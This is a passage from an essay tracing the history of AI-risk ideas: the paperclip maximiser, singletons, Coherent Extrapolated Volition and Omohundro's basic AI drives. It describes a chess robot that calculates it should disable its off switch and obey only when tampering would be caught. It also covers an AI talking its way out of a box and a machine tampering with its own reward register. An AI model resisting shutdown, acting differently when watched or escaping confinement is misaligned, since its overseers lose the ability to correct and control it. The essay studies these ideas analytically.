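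He also considered the view that we have duties only to people who exist now or will exist whatever we do. On this view, extinction would take perhaps 40 years from each of about six billion people, a terrible loss but one he put on roughly the same scale as world poverty and disease. If some people alive today might live long enough to share in the colonised universe, getting there quickly also matters, because they could die of old age first. Safety takes priority over speed only for those who also count the loss of people who would never be born.

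Later writers, many of them on the blogs and in effective altruism, changed the meaning of "astronomical waste". According to the EA Forum's page on the term, they typically use it for the value lost by never expanding into space, or by doing so badly, whereas Bostrom's title refers to the value lost through delay.

### A machine with any goal

Bostrom's fullest early treatment of AI itself is *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), a short conference paper that he described as a cartoonish sketch. In it, he argued that artificial minds needn't have human motives. A superintelligence might want only to serve humanity. It might also have a sole goal that is "completely arbitrary, such as to manufacture as many paperclips as possible", and resist any attempt to change it. If programmers gave it that goal by mistake, it would turn first the Earth and then growing parts of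 space into paperclip factories.

This is the second of the five claims, that a machine can be extremely capable without sharing any human goal, and Bostrom stated it more directly than anyone before him. But he hardly argued for it. He wrote that such a machine seemed "perfectly possible" and warned against assuming that artificial minds resemble ours. Yudkowsky had given a fuller argument in 2001, when he traced human motives to natural selection and pointed out that a designed mind wouldn't inherit them.

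Bostrom argued carefully that a superintelligence would keep its goal. He reasoned, as the Singularity Institute did in its green cars example of 2001, that a machine judges any change of goal by the goal it already has. He found this reassuring because a superintelligence that started out friendly would stay friendly, just as a true friend wouldn't take steps to become someone who wants to hurt you. He therefore recommended building the machine with one clearly identified top goal.

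Yudkowsky had used the same reasoning to give nearly the opposite advice, that a machine should treat its goals as correctable. Bostrom's design is safer if the programmers get the goal right the first time, but if they get it wrong, the machine will resist correction.

Bostrom proposed a partial remedy for mistakes in wording the goal. Programmers wouldn't always have to define the goal in detail, because they could ask the machine to work out what they really meant, or how they would judge an outcome if they had better memory and intelligence and thought about it for a very long time. Yudkowsky developed a similar proposal the following year. Like Good's plan to consult a machine about ethics, Bostrom's remedy still requires a machine that is motivated to answer honestly.

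Bostrom also cited Yudkowsky for the ideas that a superintelligence's top goal should be friendliness and that a superintelligence shut inside an isolated computer might talk its way out. For the second, he mentioned "preliminary experimental evidence", referring to the AI Box Experiment, a role-playing exercise in which Yudkowsky played the AI and tried to persuade someone to release it. The exercise is weak evidence about machines because a person played the AI, though if a human can persuade someone, a superintelligence presumably could too.

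Despite its paperclip example, the paper ends with Bostrom's advice to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". He thought we would have to take that risk sooner or later. Superintelligence could protect us from the dangers of nanotechnology if it came first, whereas in the opposite order we would face the dangers of both, one after the other.

This argument is about the best order in which to develop superintelligence and nanotechnology, and it leaves out what people could do with extra time. Waiting would be better if more years of preparation reduced the danger from superintelligence by more than they increased the danger from nanotechnology. Bostrom's own calculation in *Astronomical Waste* could justify a very long wait.

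### One power in charge

The goal of the first superintelligence matters so much in this paper because Bostrom expected that such a system might have no rivals. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2006) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control the main features of its territory. A singleton could be a superintelligent machine, a dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces.

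The case for a singleton is that it could solve problems that independent powers can't, such as arms races or the wasteful rush to colonise space that Hanson had modelled. The case against is that a bad one would ruin a whole civilisation, with no neighbours to invade it, take in its refugees or show its people a better example. Bostrom thought life from Earth would more likely than not eventually form a singleton. His evidence was the long trend from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international bodies, but that trend has never produced a single power over everyone.

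The idea of a singleton is older than the paper's publication date suggests. Bostrom was already discussing singletons in a November 1998 message to the Extropians list, where he said he was still looking for a really good definition. I. J. Good had anticipated part of the idea in 1962, when he hoped for a single machine under the United Nations.

### Who thought of the paperclips?

People usually credit the paperclip maximiser to Bostrom's 2003 paper, but Yudkowsky has claimed it too. The earliest known public mention is in Yudkowsky's message to the Extropians list on 11 March 2003, where he described the hostile AIs that worried him as "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". Bostrom's paper was for a conference in Baden-Baden that opened on 28 July, and it appeared on his website between 29 July and 5 August.

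The four-and-a-half-month gap doesn't settle who had the idea first. Authors normally submit conference papers months ahead, so Bostrom may have written his before March. Yudkowsky mentions the paperclips in passing in his message and doesn't explain them. He may have thought of them as he typed, or expected readers to know the example already, from him or somebody else.

Yudkowsky said on Sam Harris's podcast in 2018 that, as far as he knew, the idea was his. In 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find the original message. He remembered it as being about losing control of an AI's goals, which turn out to be met most efficiently by tiny molecules shaped like paperclips. The March 2003 message doesn't fit that description, because it mentions neither the molecules nor the loss of control. An earlier message may exist, but Yudkowsky was recalling it after twenty years.

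Bostrom credits nobody for the paperclip example in his paper. He cites Yudkowsky there on two other points, so he was willing to acknowledge him. This suggests that Bostrom considered the example his own or common property, though he may have heard it from someone and forgotten, as people often do.

Both men wrote on the same list and chose the same worthless product within months of each other, so coincidence is hard to believe. One of them probably got the idea from the other, perhaps in conversation, or both got it from a third person. The dated texts show only that Yudkowsky was the first known to mention a paperclip-making AI in public, and that Bostrom was the first known to explain how one could come about and what it would do.

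Yudkowsky has also said that people misunderstood the example, and LessWrong's *paperclip maximizer* page records his later explanation. In the usual version, people give the machine the wrong goal. In the version he says he intended, they give it some other goal, and its internal processes settle on one that looks completely arbitrary to us. Choosing the right goal would prevent the first failure but not the second.

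Yudkowsky's early messages don't clearly support this account. On 15 February 2004, he discussed the example on SL4 with Keith Henson, who thought a machine might reconsider once it understood what paperclips were for. It might switch from metal to plastic, then to report covers, and finally give up on paper and make magnetic media. Yudkowsky asked why any of that would matter to a mind that only wanted paperclips. He added that anyone who wanted something else "should not build a paperclip optimization process". That advice fits a builder who chooses the wrong goal, as in Bostrom's version, but one remark in an argument about something else can't show what Yudkowsky originally meant.

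Yudkowsky's answer to Henson adds a point missing from Bostrom's paper. Henson assumed that learning the purpose of paperclips would give the machine a reason to care about that purpose. Yudkowsky replied that knowledge changes how a machine pursues its goal but gives it no reason to replace the goal.

LessWrong used Bostrom's paperclip example as a label for a whole family of machines. The *Paperclip maximizer* entry on the site's old wiki also covers the machine that works on the Riemann hypothesis and the one that fills the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. Both cases were circulating before the blogs opened, so a reader who learned them there, listed under Bostrom's example, could easily misjudge their age and origin.

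Some people on the site rejected the paperclip example. One of them, an AI developer who answered questions about risk there, denied that intelligence and goals can be separated. He expected that a superintelligence with a compulsion to make paperclips would postpone making them while it developed advanced mining, manufacturing and space travel. This is a poor counterexample, because a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would have good reason to build the mines and spacecraft first.

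The credit given on LessWrong has also changed. The old wiki named Bostrom's 2003 paper as the first description. According to the edit history of the site's *paperclip maximizer* page, a later version credited conversations between Yudkowsky and Bostrom in about 2003, and an editor then changed this to a first mention by Yudkowsky on the Extropians list. The newest wording agrees with the earliest known date. The page now calls the machine a "squiggle maximizer", a name neither man used in his 2003 texts.

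## Coherent Extrapolated Volition and its forerunners in philosophy

Bostrom and Yudkowsky both expected a superintelligence to keep its initial goal unless its designers arranged otherwise, so someone had to decide what that goal should be. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that the machine should predict what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better, and act on that prediction. He illustrated the idea, usually shortened to CEV, with an example in which a man called Fred chooses between two boxes.

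Fred wants a diamond that is in box B, but he wrongly guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box. Giving him box A would follow his request without helping him. His decision is box A, but his "volition", in Yudkowsky's sense, is box B, because he asked for A only to get the diamond.

The gap between decision and volition is small here, but it can be very large. Yudkowsky next makes Fred a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks what sort of AI Fred would want. Fred would need years of education to answer, and his answer might depend on how those years went. But even without that education, and even if he doesn't know what a paperclip is, Fred wouldn't want a machine to fill the solar system with paperclips.

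### How the extrapolation works

Yudkowsky summed up a person's extrapolated volition in four clauses, each of which changes the person whose wishes the machine is predicting:

- **Knew more.** Fred learns which box holds the diamond.
- **Thought faster.** This also covers thinking better. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might, after another week's thought, prefer a simple method with three ropes and a teddy bear.
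- **Were more the people we wished we were.** Fred has decided to kill Steve, supposedly to protect others. His real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow. The man he hopes to become would be horrified, so the killing is not part of his volition.
- **Had grown up farther together.** The machine must predict how people would influence one another, because a person who matured "alone in a padded cell" might miss whatever makes people kinder in company.

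The machine then looks for wishes that many extrapolated people share, but it also weighs how strong and clear those wishes are. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%.

Yudkowsky named three things that make an extrapolation less trustworthy, and expected to replace them with something more elegant. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when the machine can predict only that you have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when you wouldn't want the banana if you got it but would complain if you didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain your volition to you as you are now. At short distance you would readily agree, at medium distance you would need long education and argument, and at long distance you would find the result incomprehensible.

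All three weaken a demand more than a veto. Steering humanity into one narrow future requires much more agreement than ruling one out. Suppose our distant future selves have an 80% chance of valuing cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't grasp. Yudkowsky thought this might be a poor reason to make people eat cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

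Two days later he moved this rule to a list of features that a pleasant future might have, because if every change needed broad agreement, humanity might never get rid of the programmers' first, flawed attempt. He said the rule should be in the starting program only if it didn't obstruct later improvements.

Yudkowsky meant this starting program, which he called the "initial dynamic", to be temporary. Its main task was to work out what program humanity would want to run, which might be a better way of extrapolating volitions, a constitution, or no AI at all. If people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the machine should shut down safely rather than guess. He preferred a collective process to granting each person their own wish, because a collective could vote to give individuals separate control, but separate individuals could not revise the rules that divided control between them.

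### The majority and the last judge

A collective process can also go badly for a minority. Yudkowsky imagined that 80% of humanity might remain selfish even after extrapolation. They might agree to let anyone with enough computing power create and torture innocent minds, since they would lose nothing themselves. He called this "a real possibility" but refused to add a bill of rights, because he thought that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

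He suggested a possible safeguard called the Last Judge, a tolerant person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. The programmers could switch the system off but not steer it. He would allow them perhaps three attempts, which amounts to choosing among three outcomes, or log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits of influence over the future.

But Yudkowsky also gave a good reason to distrust the judge's reaction. Interracial marriage would have horrified an American from 1800 who was shown the year 2000, and Yudkowsky thought that something in any good future would horrify us too. A judge who recoils may therefore be looking at a moral catastrophe or at moral progress. He said the problem deserved its own essay.

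Yudkowsky warned that the hardest part of Friendly AI was finding any framework for goals that wouldn't accidentally wipe out humanity, as a machine trained to make people smile might. He ranked choosing something good for the machine to do, the problem CEV addressed, midway in theoretical difficulty between that and keeping a goal stable while the machine rewrites itself. Because people most enjoyed arguing about this choice, he required SL4 subscribers who wanted to speculate about CEV's results to donate to the Singularity Institute. They could give $10 for 48 hours of speculation, or $1,000 for a pass lasting until the Singularity.

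Yudkowsky also argued in the text that human values are too complicated to write down. Suppose we could express everything people care about as a sum, U₁(x) + U₂(x) + U₃(x) + ..., with one term for each of hundreds of human drives. A machine that follows ten moral principles might get the first ten terms roughly right, but it would ignore U₁₁ to U₂₄₅ and could keep us from harm at the cost of our liberty. The figure of 245 is only illustrative, and Yudkowsky granted that people don't have utility functions. He published this argument nearly five years before his blog post "Value Is Fragile".

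### What philosophers had already worked out

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, told a story much like Fred's. Lonnie, a traveller in a foreign country, feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who knows everything about Lonnie's body and circumstances and reasons perfectly. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear liquids, so clear liquids are good for Lonnie.

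Railton asked what Lonnie-Plus would want if he were in Lonnie's place, because the two may have different needs. A person who already knows everything doesn't want more information for himself, but he might want it for his ignorant counterpart. Fred's story leaves out this step, and the better-informed Fred chooses box B. This does no harm when the prize is a diamond, which both Freds want, but an extrapolated humanity might want things that suit only itself. Giving less weight to the demands of distant selves deals with part of this problem.

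In 1952, Roderick Firth defined right as whatever a single idealised observer, the same for everyone, would approve of. The philosopher Jason Kawall calls his account perhaps the best-known explicit defence of an ideal observer theory. According to an online entry from EPFL, a Swiss technical university, the observer knows every nonmoral fact, can picture everything at once, and is disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise normal. Firth left out moral knowledge because a definition of right that relied on the observer already knowing what is right would be circular.

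Yudkowsky avoided a similar circularity when a reader suggested following the wisest people. He replied that a machine can't learn what wisdom is by asking a wiser version of you, because it would first need to know what "wiser" meant. It can instead ask what you would call wise if you knew more and thought faster, then repeat the question using that answer. Firth's observer has no personal attachments, but Yudkowsky wanted the extrapolation to keep people's loves, humour and mischief.

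John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) made the term "reflective equilibrium" famous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes philosophers adjusting their principles to fit their judgments about cases, or the reverse. Yudkowsky likewise wanted a person's volition to include only the desires the person would want included. But Rawls expected people to do this thinking themselves, while Yudkowsky expected a machine to predict where it would lead, and even a correct prediction that people will agree to something doesn't mean they have agreed to it.

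*Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 1999), a reprint of David Lewis's contribution to a 1989 symposium, is the closest match to the general form of CEV. Lewis defined values, roughly, as whatever we would tend to value under ideal conditions. He pointed out that this leaves open which conditions are ideal and who "we" are. Yudkowsky's four clauses specify the conditions, and for "we" he chose all the humans alive when the machine runs.

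Yudkowsky's real additions come from designing a machine that had to work. Railton suggested in a footnote that a series of small changes in belief might turn an ordinary person into the ideal one, provided that the order of the changes didn't matter, which he called "a big 'if'". Yudkowsky's machine would check whether the order mattered by measuring the spread of possible results, and would leave humanity's options open where it did. Yudkowsky also combined the volitions of billions of people and let the result replace the procedure that had produced it. None of the four philosophers needed these steps, because they were explaining what value or justice is.

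### Borrowing or rediscovery?

The 2004 text mentions none of these philosophers and has no bibliography. Yudkowsky wrote that he began thinking about volition when he read Greg Egan's science fiction novel *Diaspora*. He also recalled working on self-modifying goal systems when he was younger: "I knew the math, but I didn't know the standard names." He was self-taught, and it would be in character for him to have rediscovered the philosophers' ideas on his own.

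The examples also suggest that Yudkowsky didn't borrow directly from Railton. Yudkowsky's is about a diamond in a box, and Railton's is about a dehydrated tourist who asks for milk. In both, someone asks for the wrong thing out of ignorance, but that is the obvious way to make the point. Railton's footnote does use the word "extrapolation", but the word is too ordinary to prove much.

An indirect route through Bostrom is more likely. Bostrom, a trained philosopher, had made similar suggestions in his 1998 exchange with Yudkowsky on the Extropians list and in his 2003 paper. Yet Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 that he hadn't seen "a single other proposal" for AI morality that allowed for humanity regretting the programmers' choices. This is surprising, because Bostrom's 2003 suggestion at least partly allowed for it.

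Yudkowsky probably developed CEV without reading Railton or Lewis, but not in isolation from philosophy. In 1874, Henry Sidgwick had already considered defining what is good for people by their better-informed wishes, so Yudkowsky did not originate that idea. He does seem to have been the first to develop it into a plan for a machine acting for everyone.

### The metaethics essays of 2008

In the summer of 2008 Yudkowsky wrote a series of posts for Overcoming Bias on metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what could make them true. Their central idea had already appeared in the 2004 text, where he wrote that all he could do was take the reply he would give if he knew more, thought faster and had grown up farther with others, "and call it the right answer". In the post "The Meaning of Right" he treated our present values as an approximation to those we would hold after hearing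 every argument, to the extent that this extrapolation is coherent. He still held that moral beliefs have physical causes in human brains and that this does not discredit them. He wrote much less in these posts about combining people's volitions, which had taken up much of the earlier text.

The philosopher Toby Ord recognised the type of theory at once and asked in a comment whether Yudkowsky meant that "I should do X" means "I would try to do X if I were fully informed". Yudkowsky said no in an August post called "Morality as Fixed Computation". He argued that if "right" meant whatever a person would want, a machine could make its job easier by altering the person to want something simple. He held that "right" refers to the standard we actually use, and that a pill that made us enjoy murder would change our wants without making murder right.

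This deals with a problem Lewis had noticed in his own theory, which came "too close for comfort" to implying that different things would have been values if our dispositions had been different. Philosophers had already discussed this solution, and Michael Smith criticised a version of it at the same symposium, in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989). Smith wrote that someone who cares about justice may dislike the person he would be if he didn't, but that person would dislike him for caring about more than himself. Neither dislike shows that the other person has made a mistake.

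Yudkowsky in effect answered that the other person isn't asking what is right. He illustrated this with an imaginary species that cares only about sorting pebbles into heaps of the correct size. The pebble-sorters are answering a question about pebbles, so they aren't mistaken about morality. I think Smith's point still holds, since Yudkowsky's answer gives them no reason to care about our question. The point matters less to a designer who wants a machine to follow human standards and doesn't have to persuade the pebble-sorters.

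### The link to the literature

The connection with academic philosophy became explicit on LessWrong in 2012. That year Muehlhauser and Helm recommended theories based on idealised preferences as a promising approach to machine ethics. In December Muehlhauser and a co-author posting as crazy88 compared CEV with what the philosopher Connie Rosati had called Ideal Advisor theories. They traced the idea from Sidgwick through Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi to Railton, and distinguished it from Firth's theory, in which the ideal judge is an impartial observer rather than a better version of oneself.

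"Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV" argues that CEV has the easier task, because it only has to help a machine find out with reasonable accuracy what people value, whereas an Ideal Advisor theory has to define what value is. This fits Yudkowsky's statement that a CEV would have no moral authority, but not his remark about calling its answer right. The contrast is also less sharp for Railton, who wrote that clear liquids are good for Lonnie, the dehydrated traveler in his example, because of facts about Lonnie's body and situation. The wishes of Lonnie-Plus, his fully informed self, merely reflect those facts.

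A long comment under the post, apparently by Yudkowsky, used chess to explain the difference. Telling a programmer to make the computer play "good moves" is useless, even if you add that good moves are wise and well informed. The programmer needs a definition of winning that a computer can check, and can then look for ways to approximate perfect play. CEV was an attempt to give beneficial AI that kind of definition.

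David Sobel had raised a serious difficulty for all such theories in 1994. He argued that comparing two lives properly may require living both, but living one can leave you unable to experience the other without bias. The adviser could live each life in turn and forget it before starting the next. But when all the memories came back, the adviser would be judging every life from a perspective found in none of them, and might have gone mad.

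Muehlhauser and crazy88 replied with a version of a parliament that Bostrom proposed in 2009. The machine would simulate many versions of a person, each developed along a different path, and let some of them vote and trade. None of them would need to forget anything. But Muehlhauser and crazy88 admitted that no member would have lived all the lives, so each might misjudge the others.

A separate comment under the post makes a better reply, that having lived a life doesn't necessarily make you the best judge of it. Yudkowsky, if he wrote this one too, pointed out that a version of him addicted to heroin would think heroin an excellent idea, and he didn't want that to count as a reason to give him any. Experience can corrupt judgment as well as inform it, so someone has to decide which experiences to trust. If the programmers decide, they are making the kind of moral choice that CEV was supposed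 to keep them from making.

The clauses later moved closer to Railton's. The summary that opens *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, describes people who would know everything the AI knows, think as fast as it does, know themselves perfectly, and have better self-control. The clause about growing up together is gone. The entry recommends CEV only to those who are extremely confident that they can align a very advanced AI with a complicated target.

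## Omohundro's basic AI drives

Steve Omohundro asked what a powerful machine would do with almost any goal, whereas Coherent Extrapolated Volition was a proposal about which goal to give it. He concluded that even a robot built only to play chess could be dangerous. His own company, Self-Aware Systems, was working on self-improving software.

Omohundro presented the argument on 9 September 2007 at the Singularity Institute's summit in San Francisco, which about 1,000 people attended, and then wrote it up in two papers. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), he predicted that self-improving systems would show four "drives": efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), written for the first conference on artificial general intelligence, he made the case more directly and divided the drives differently. He used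 "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

### Why a machine would become rational

Omohundro wanted a result that covered every kind of AI, including neural networks, theorem provers and evolved programs. Economists already had a theory of rational choice, which von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern began in the 1940s. But it starts from axioms, and an AI with a messy history may not obey them. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, Omohundro explained that he had therefore rebuilt the theory on what he called vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is anything that makes a system use up resources without getting anything it values in return.

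A circular preference is the simplest kind of inconsistent preference. Omohundro imagined someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. This person would keep driving in circles, and if each leg cost $5, they would spend $15 on every circuit to end up where they started.

Inconsistent beliefs about probability can also cost a system money. Suppose it gives each horse in a two-horse race a 60% chance of winning. It will pay up to 60 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if the first horse wins, and the same for a ticket on the second. A bookmaker can sell it both tickets for a total of $1.20 and pay out $1 whichever horse wins.

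According to the theorem, a system with no such vulnerabilities must behave as if it had two things: a utility function U, which gives every outcome a number for how desirable it is, and a set of probabilities P. It acts as if it always chose the action a with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = sum over all outcomes of P(outcome given a) × U(outcome)

The theorem describes systems without vulnerabilities but doesn't show that any system will become one. Omohundro relied on self-improvement to argue that they would. Natural selection removes only the weaknesses that cause trouble in situations that actually arise. He remembered a bird that mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a rival and came back to attack it every day for a month. A machine that can inspect its own program could look for such flaws before anything exploited them, and it would have a reason to remove them because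 they might make it lose resources it needs.

Once a system chooses by expected utility, the main drives follow quickly:

- **Improving itself.** A better algorithm raises the machine's performance for the whole of its future.
- **Keeping its goals.** As in the Singularity Institute's green cars example, the machine judges any new goal by its present one.
- **Protecting itself.** Most goals go unfulfilled if the machine that pursues them stops running.
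- **Acquiring resources.** Space, time, matter and usable energy help with almost any goal.

### The chess robot

Suppose the robot's utility is the total number of games it will win. If it stays on, it expects to play 1,000 more games and win 90% of them, but it estimates a 20% chance that its operators will permanently switch it off today. Disabling the switch would take as long as playing 50 games and cut the chance of a shutdown to 2%.

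Do nothing: 0.80 × 1,000 × 0.9 = 720 expected wins

Disable the switch: 0.98 × 950 × 0.9 ≈ 838 expected wins

The robot therefore disables the switch, and would do so even if the job took as long as 180 games. Nobody programmed it to survive. It avoids being turned off only because it can't win games while off, and its calculation doesn't include its operators' wishes.

The same calculation can lead a weaker robot to obey. If tampering with the switch would probably alert the operators and leave only a 50% chance of staying on, the robot expects about 428 wins from tampering, so it leaves the switch alone. The operators can then infer very little from its good behaviour about what it would do with better odds. Yudkowsky had made this point to Hibbard on SL4 in 2003.

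The robot would also play better with more computing power and money for chess books and tutors. According to Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), this gives it a reason to break into computers and rob banks. If it plans far enough ahead, it also has a reason to build a spaceship, because most of the available matter and energy is in space.

Omohundro didn't expect designers to escape these problems by forbidding the machine to change itself. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), an edited transcript of his March 2008 conference presentation, he considered a machine with a built-in revulsion against editing its own code. Such a machine could still build a second program to do the new calculations. He called self-improvement "in some sense a force of nature" and thought it better to accept it. His argument is convincing for a machine clever enough to get round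 any barrier, but less so for the first machines people build, when barriers might still work.

A self-improving machine could also cheat. The robot needs an internal register to count its wins, and if its utility is the number in that register, it can raise the number without playing chess. Omohundro compared this to rats that kept pressing a lever to stimulate their own pleasure centres and ignored food. He thought designers could avoid the problem by defining utility as games won in the world, which would give the robot a reason to keep the register accurate. But a machine learns about the world only through what it can observe, and Hibbard and Yudkowsky had already argued for years about how hard it is to make a machine pursue what a signal represents rather than the signal itself.

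### The exceptions

Omohundro (2016) recalled in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that his papers had described "perverse" goals to which the drives don't apply, such as a system's goal of turning itself off. He thought such goals didn't matter for most real systems. Designers can also give a machine a goal that opposes one of the drives, and the machine will pursue it, though it may achieve its other goals less well.

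He allowed three exceptions to the rule that a machine will keep its utility function:

- The function may refer to itself. If a machine's utility is the length of time for which its stored utility function reads zero, the best thing it can do is set the function to zero.
- The function may be so large that storing it is costly. The machine could then delete the parts that deal with situations it never expects to meet.
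- The machine may gain from a commitment. If it gives itself a taste for revenge, even costly revenge, and lets its rivals see this, they have a reason not to attack it.

Omohundro credited the third exception to Carl Shulman and found it the most interesting. It is also the most troublesome for his argument, because it requires only a rival that can check the machine's goals, rather than a peculiar goal or a shortage of memory. A world with several advanced AIs might contain many such rivals.

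### Beside the convergent subgoals of 2001

Yudkowsky, in *Creating Friendly AI*, had reached much of the same list six years before Omohundro's first paper. The overlap is large:

| Subgoal | Yudkowsky, 2001 | Omohundro, 2007–08 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | Yes, as the most obvious case | Yes |
| Survival | Yes, as a way to keep an effective agent with the same goals in existence | Yes, because a machine that is off achieves nothing |
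| Keeping its goals | Yes, but designers should prevent it | Yes, with three exceptions |
| Resources | Yes, up to the whole solar system | Yes, including by theft and fraud |
| Curiosity or creativity | Yes, along with something like an aesthetic sense | Yes, possibly leading to music and poetry |
| Efficiency | Only as part of being effective | Yes, as a drive of its own |
| Becoming a rational maximiser | No, he starts from a system with goals | Yes, from the theorem about vulnerabilities |
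| Guarding the record of success | Not on the list | Yes |

Yudkowsky and Omohundro differ most on survival. Yudkowsky thought a machine should be content to give way to a more capable successor with the same goals. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* later listed a similar case as an exception to Omohundro's thesis, in which a weaker AI might destroy itself to make way for a stronger one that shared its goals. Self-Aware Systems argued that this should be rare because a machine can be surer of its own commitment to its goals than of anyone else's. It would therefore usually prefer to preserve itself, even when copies of it exist.

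Omohundro's main addition was the argument that AI systems would become rational maximisers whatever their original design. Yudkowsky had described what a system with supergoals would do, so a reader could object that real AI programs might not work that way. Omohundro also published in the proceedings of a scientific conference, whereas Yudkowsky's institute had published *Creating Friendly AI* itself.

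Peter McCluskey, one of the people behind Overcoming Bias, wrote in *Steve Omohundro on AI Risks* (2008) that Omohundro's most important concerns resembled Yudkowsky's, but that Omohundro's style was more organised and more likely to convince mainstream researchers. McCluskey also liked that Omohundro's argument hardly depended on how fast AI takes off. He had found Yudkowsky's claims about speed suspicious.

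Yudkowsky and Omohundro drew up similar lists of subgoals and disagreed about them less than their wording suggests. In 2001 Yudkowsky thought convergent subgoals were manageable, but he was describing a machine with the right supergoals. Omohundro warned that a chess robot would behave like a "human sociopath obsessed with playing chess" unless someone designed it very carefully. He was describing a robot whose designers had thought only about chess. Both accepted that the right top-level goal would keep the dangerous subgoals in check. By 2007 Yudkowsky had also lost confidence in his own method for supplying that goal, so his view had already moved towards Omohundro's.

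Their remedies were further apart. Yudkowsky wanted a machine that treated its goals as open to correction, while Omohundro wanted designers to write an explicit utility function at the start, because otherwise the system would choose one for itself. At a Foresight Institute meeting on 4 November 2007, Omohundro also put a lot of faith in institutions. A society that reliably punishes bad behaviour can get even psychopaths to behave, and he hoped that a constitution and property rights would do the same for AI. He admitted that ordinary humans wouldn't be strong enough to enforce them and that we would need other AIs to do it, which leaves the problem of getting those AIs' utility functions right.

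### Did he get the idea from Yudkowsky?

Omohundro had ample opportunity to encounter Yudkowsky's ideas. By 1 October 2007 he was on the Singularity Institute's advisory board. At the Singularity Summit he quoted Good's paragraph on the intelligence explosion and remarked that "Eliezer" had already mentioned it, so he had evidently heard Yudkowsky speak. Self-Aware Systems (2009) records that the institute interviewed him for 25 minutes that October. He also took comments on his second paper on the drives from Shulman, who later wrote a paper about them for the institute.

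The content of Omohundro's argument, however, suggests that he didn't take it from Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*. In his talks he traced the theory behind it to von Neumann, Morgenstern and the later economists and statisticians who extended their work. He spoke of subgoals, as Yudkowsky did, but that is an ordinary word in AI research, and he didn't use Yudkowsky's more unusual "supergoal". His example of a chess robot is also very different from a machine that proves the Riemann hypothesis or fills the galaxy with smiles. If he had borrowed the argument, he would probably have kept at least one of Yudkowsky's odd examples. He also had a practical reason to work on the question, since he was trying to build a self-improving system.

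Omohundro also credited people for small contributions. In a ten-minute talk, he named Shulman as the source of a single exception, which makes it less likely that he would knowingly have hidden a larger influence. The derivation from economics was therefore almost certainly his own. It is harder to tell where he got the conclusion that machines will seek survival and resources. People around the institute had been discussing it for six years by 2007, so he could have heard it in conversation without reading Yudkowsky's book. Yudkowsky still gets credit for being first to make the claim with an argument, and Omohundro for giving it a new and more general one.

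On 15 November 2007, the blog Overcoming Bias carried a related post, *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, in which Yudkowsky (2007) described someone who wants chocolate, and therefore wants to drive to the supermarket, get into the car and find the car keys. When the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed the shop's chocolate, the person no longer has a reason to find the keys. This repeats the 2001 model, including the step of getting into the car. JoshuaFox and TheAncientGeek, in *Terminal Value*, confirm that "supergoal" was Yudkowsky's earlier word for a terminal value. But Yudkowsky's post is about distinguishing means from ends, not the separate claim that very different ends call for the same means, which he and Omohundro had both made elsewhere by then.

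### Bostrom supplies the name

The usual name for this idea comes from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which stated the "instrumental convergence thesis": some instrumental goals would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom listed five such goals: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and acquiring resources. He paired this with the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

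Bostrom credited Omohundro in a footnote for "two pioneering papers" and said that the underlying idea was the same as his own. But he disliked the word "drive" because it suggests that the machine feels an urge. He pointed out that most people have a good instrumental reason to file a tax return, but we wouldn't say they have a drive to do it.

He also qualified the thesis. An agent that can copy itself may not mind losing one particular body or program, so he treated keeping one's goals as more basic than survival. Clever agents will sometimes prefer to know less, if gaining the knowledge would take more resources than it is worth. An agent among equally powerful rivals may find no unclaimed resources worth having. But modest goals are less of a safeguard than they look, because a machine told to make exactly 32 paperclips could go on using resources indefinitely to check its count.

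*Creating Friendly AI* isn't in Bostrom's reference list, although he had cited a draft of it in 2002 and does cite two later works by Yudkowsky. A scholar tracing the idea back through the 2012 paper's footnotes would therefore stop at Omohundro. Yet Bostrom's version is closer to Yudkowsky's than to Omohundro's in two respects. Yudkowsky had used the word "convergent" in his section heading, and he too had derived survival from the need to keep an agent with the right goals in existence. Bostrom may have remembered some of this from a decade earlier, but neither resemblance proves it, since the word is ordinary and the point about survival occurs fairly naturally to anyone who thinks about software that can be copied. In 2014 Bostrom put both theses into a chapter of *Superintelligence* with the same title as the paper, and "instrumental convergence" became the standard term.

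### Does the derivation hold?

The weakest step is the one from the theorem to the machine. A system that isn't a perfect maximiser can lose resources for nothing, but it doesn't follow that the system will turn itself into a maximiser. Armstrong, in *AI prediction case study 5*, gave several reasons why it might not:

- Calculating the expected utility of every action takes far too much computing power, so a real machine can get only some of the benefits.
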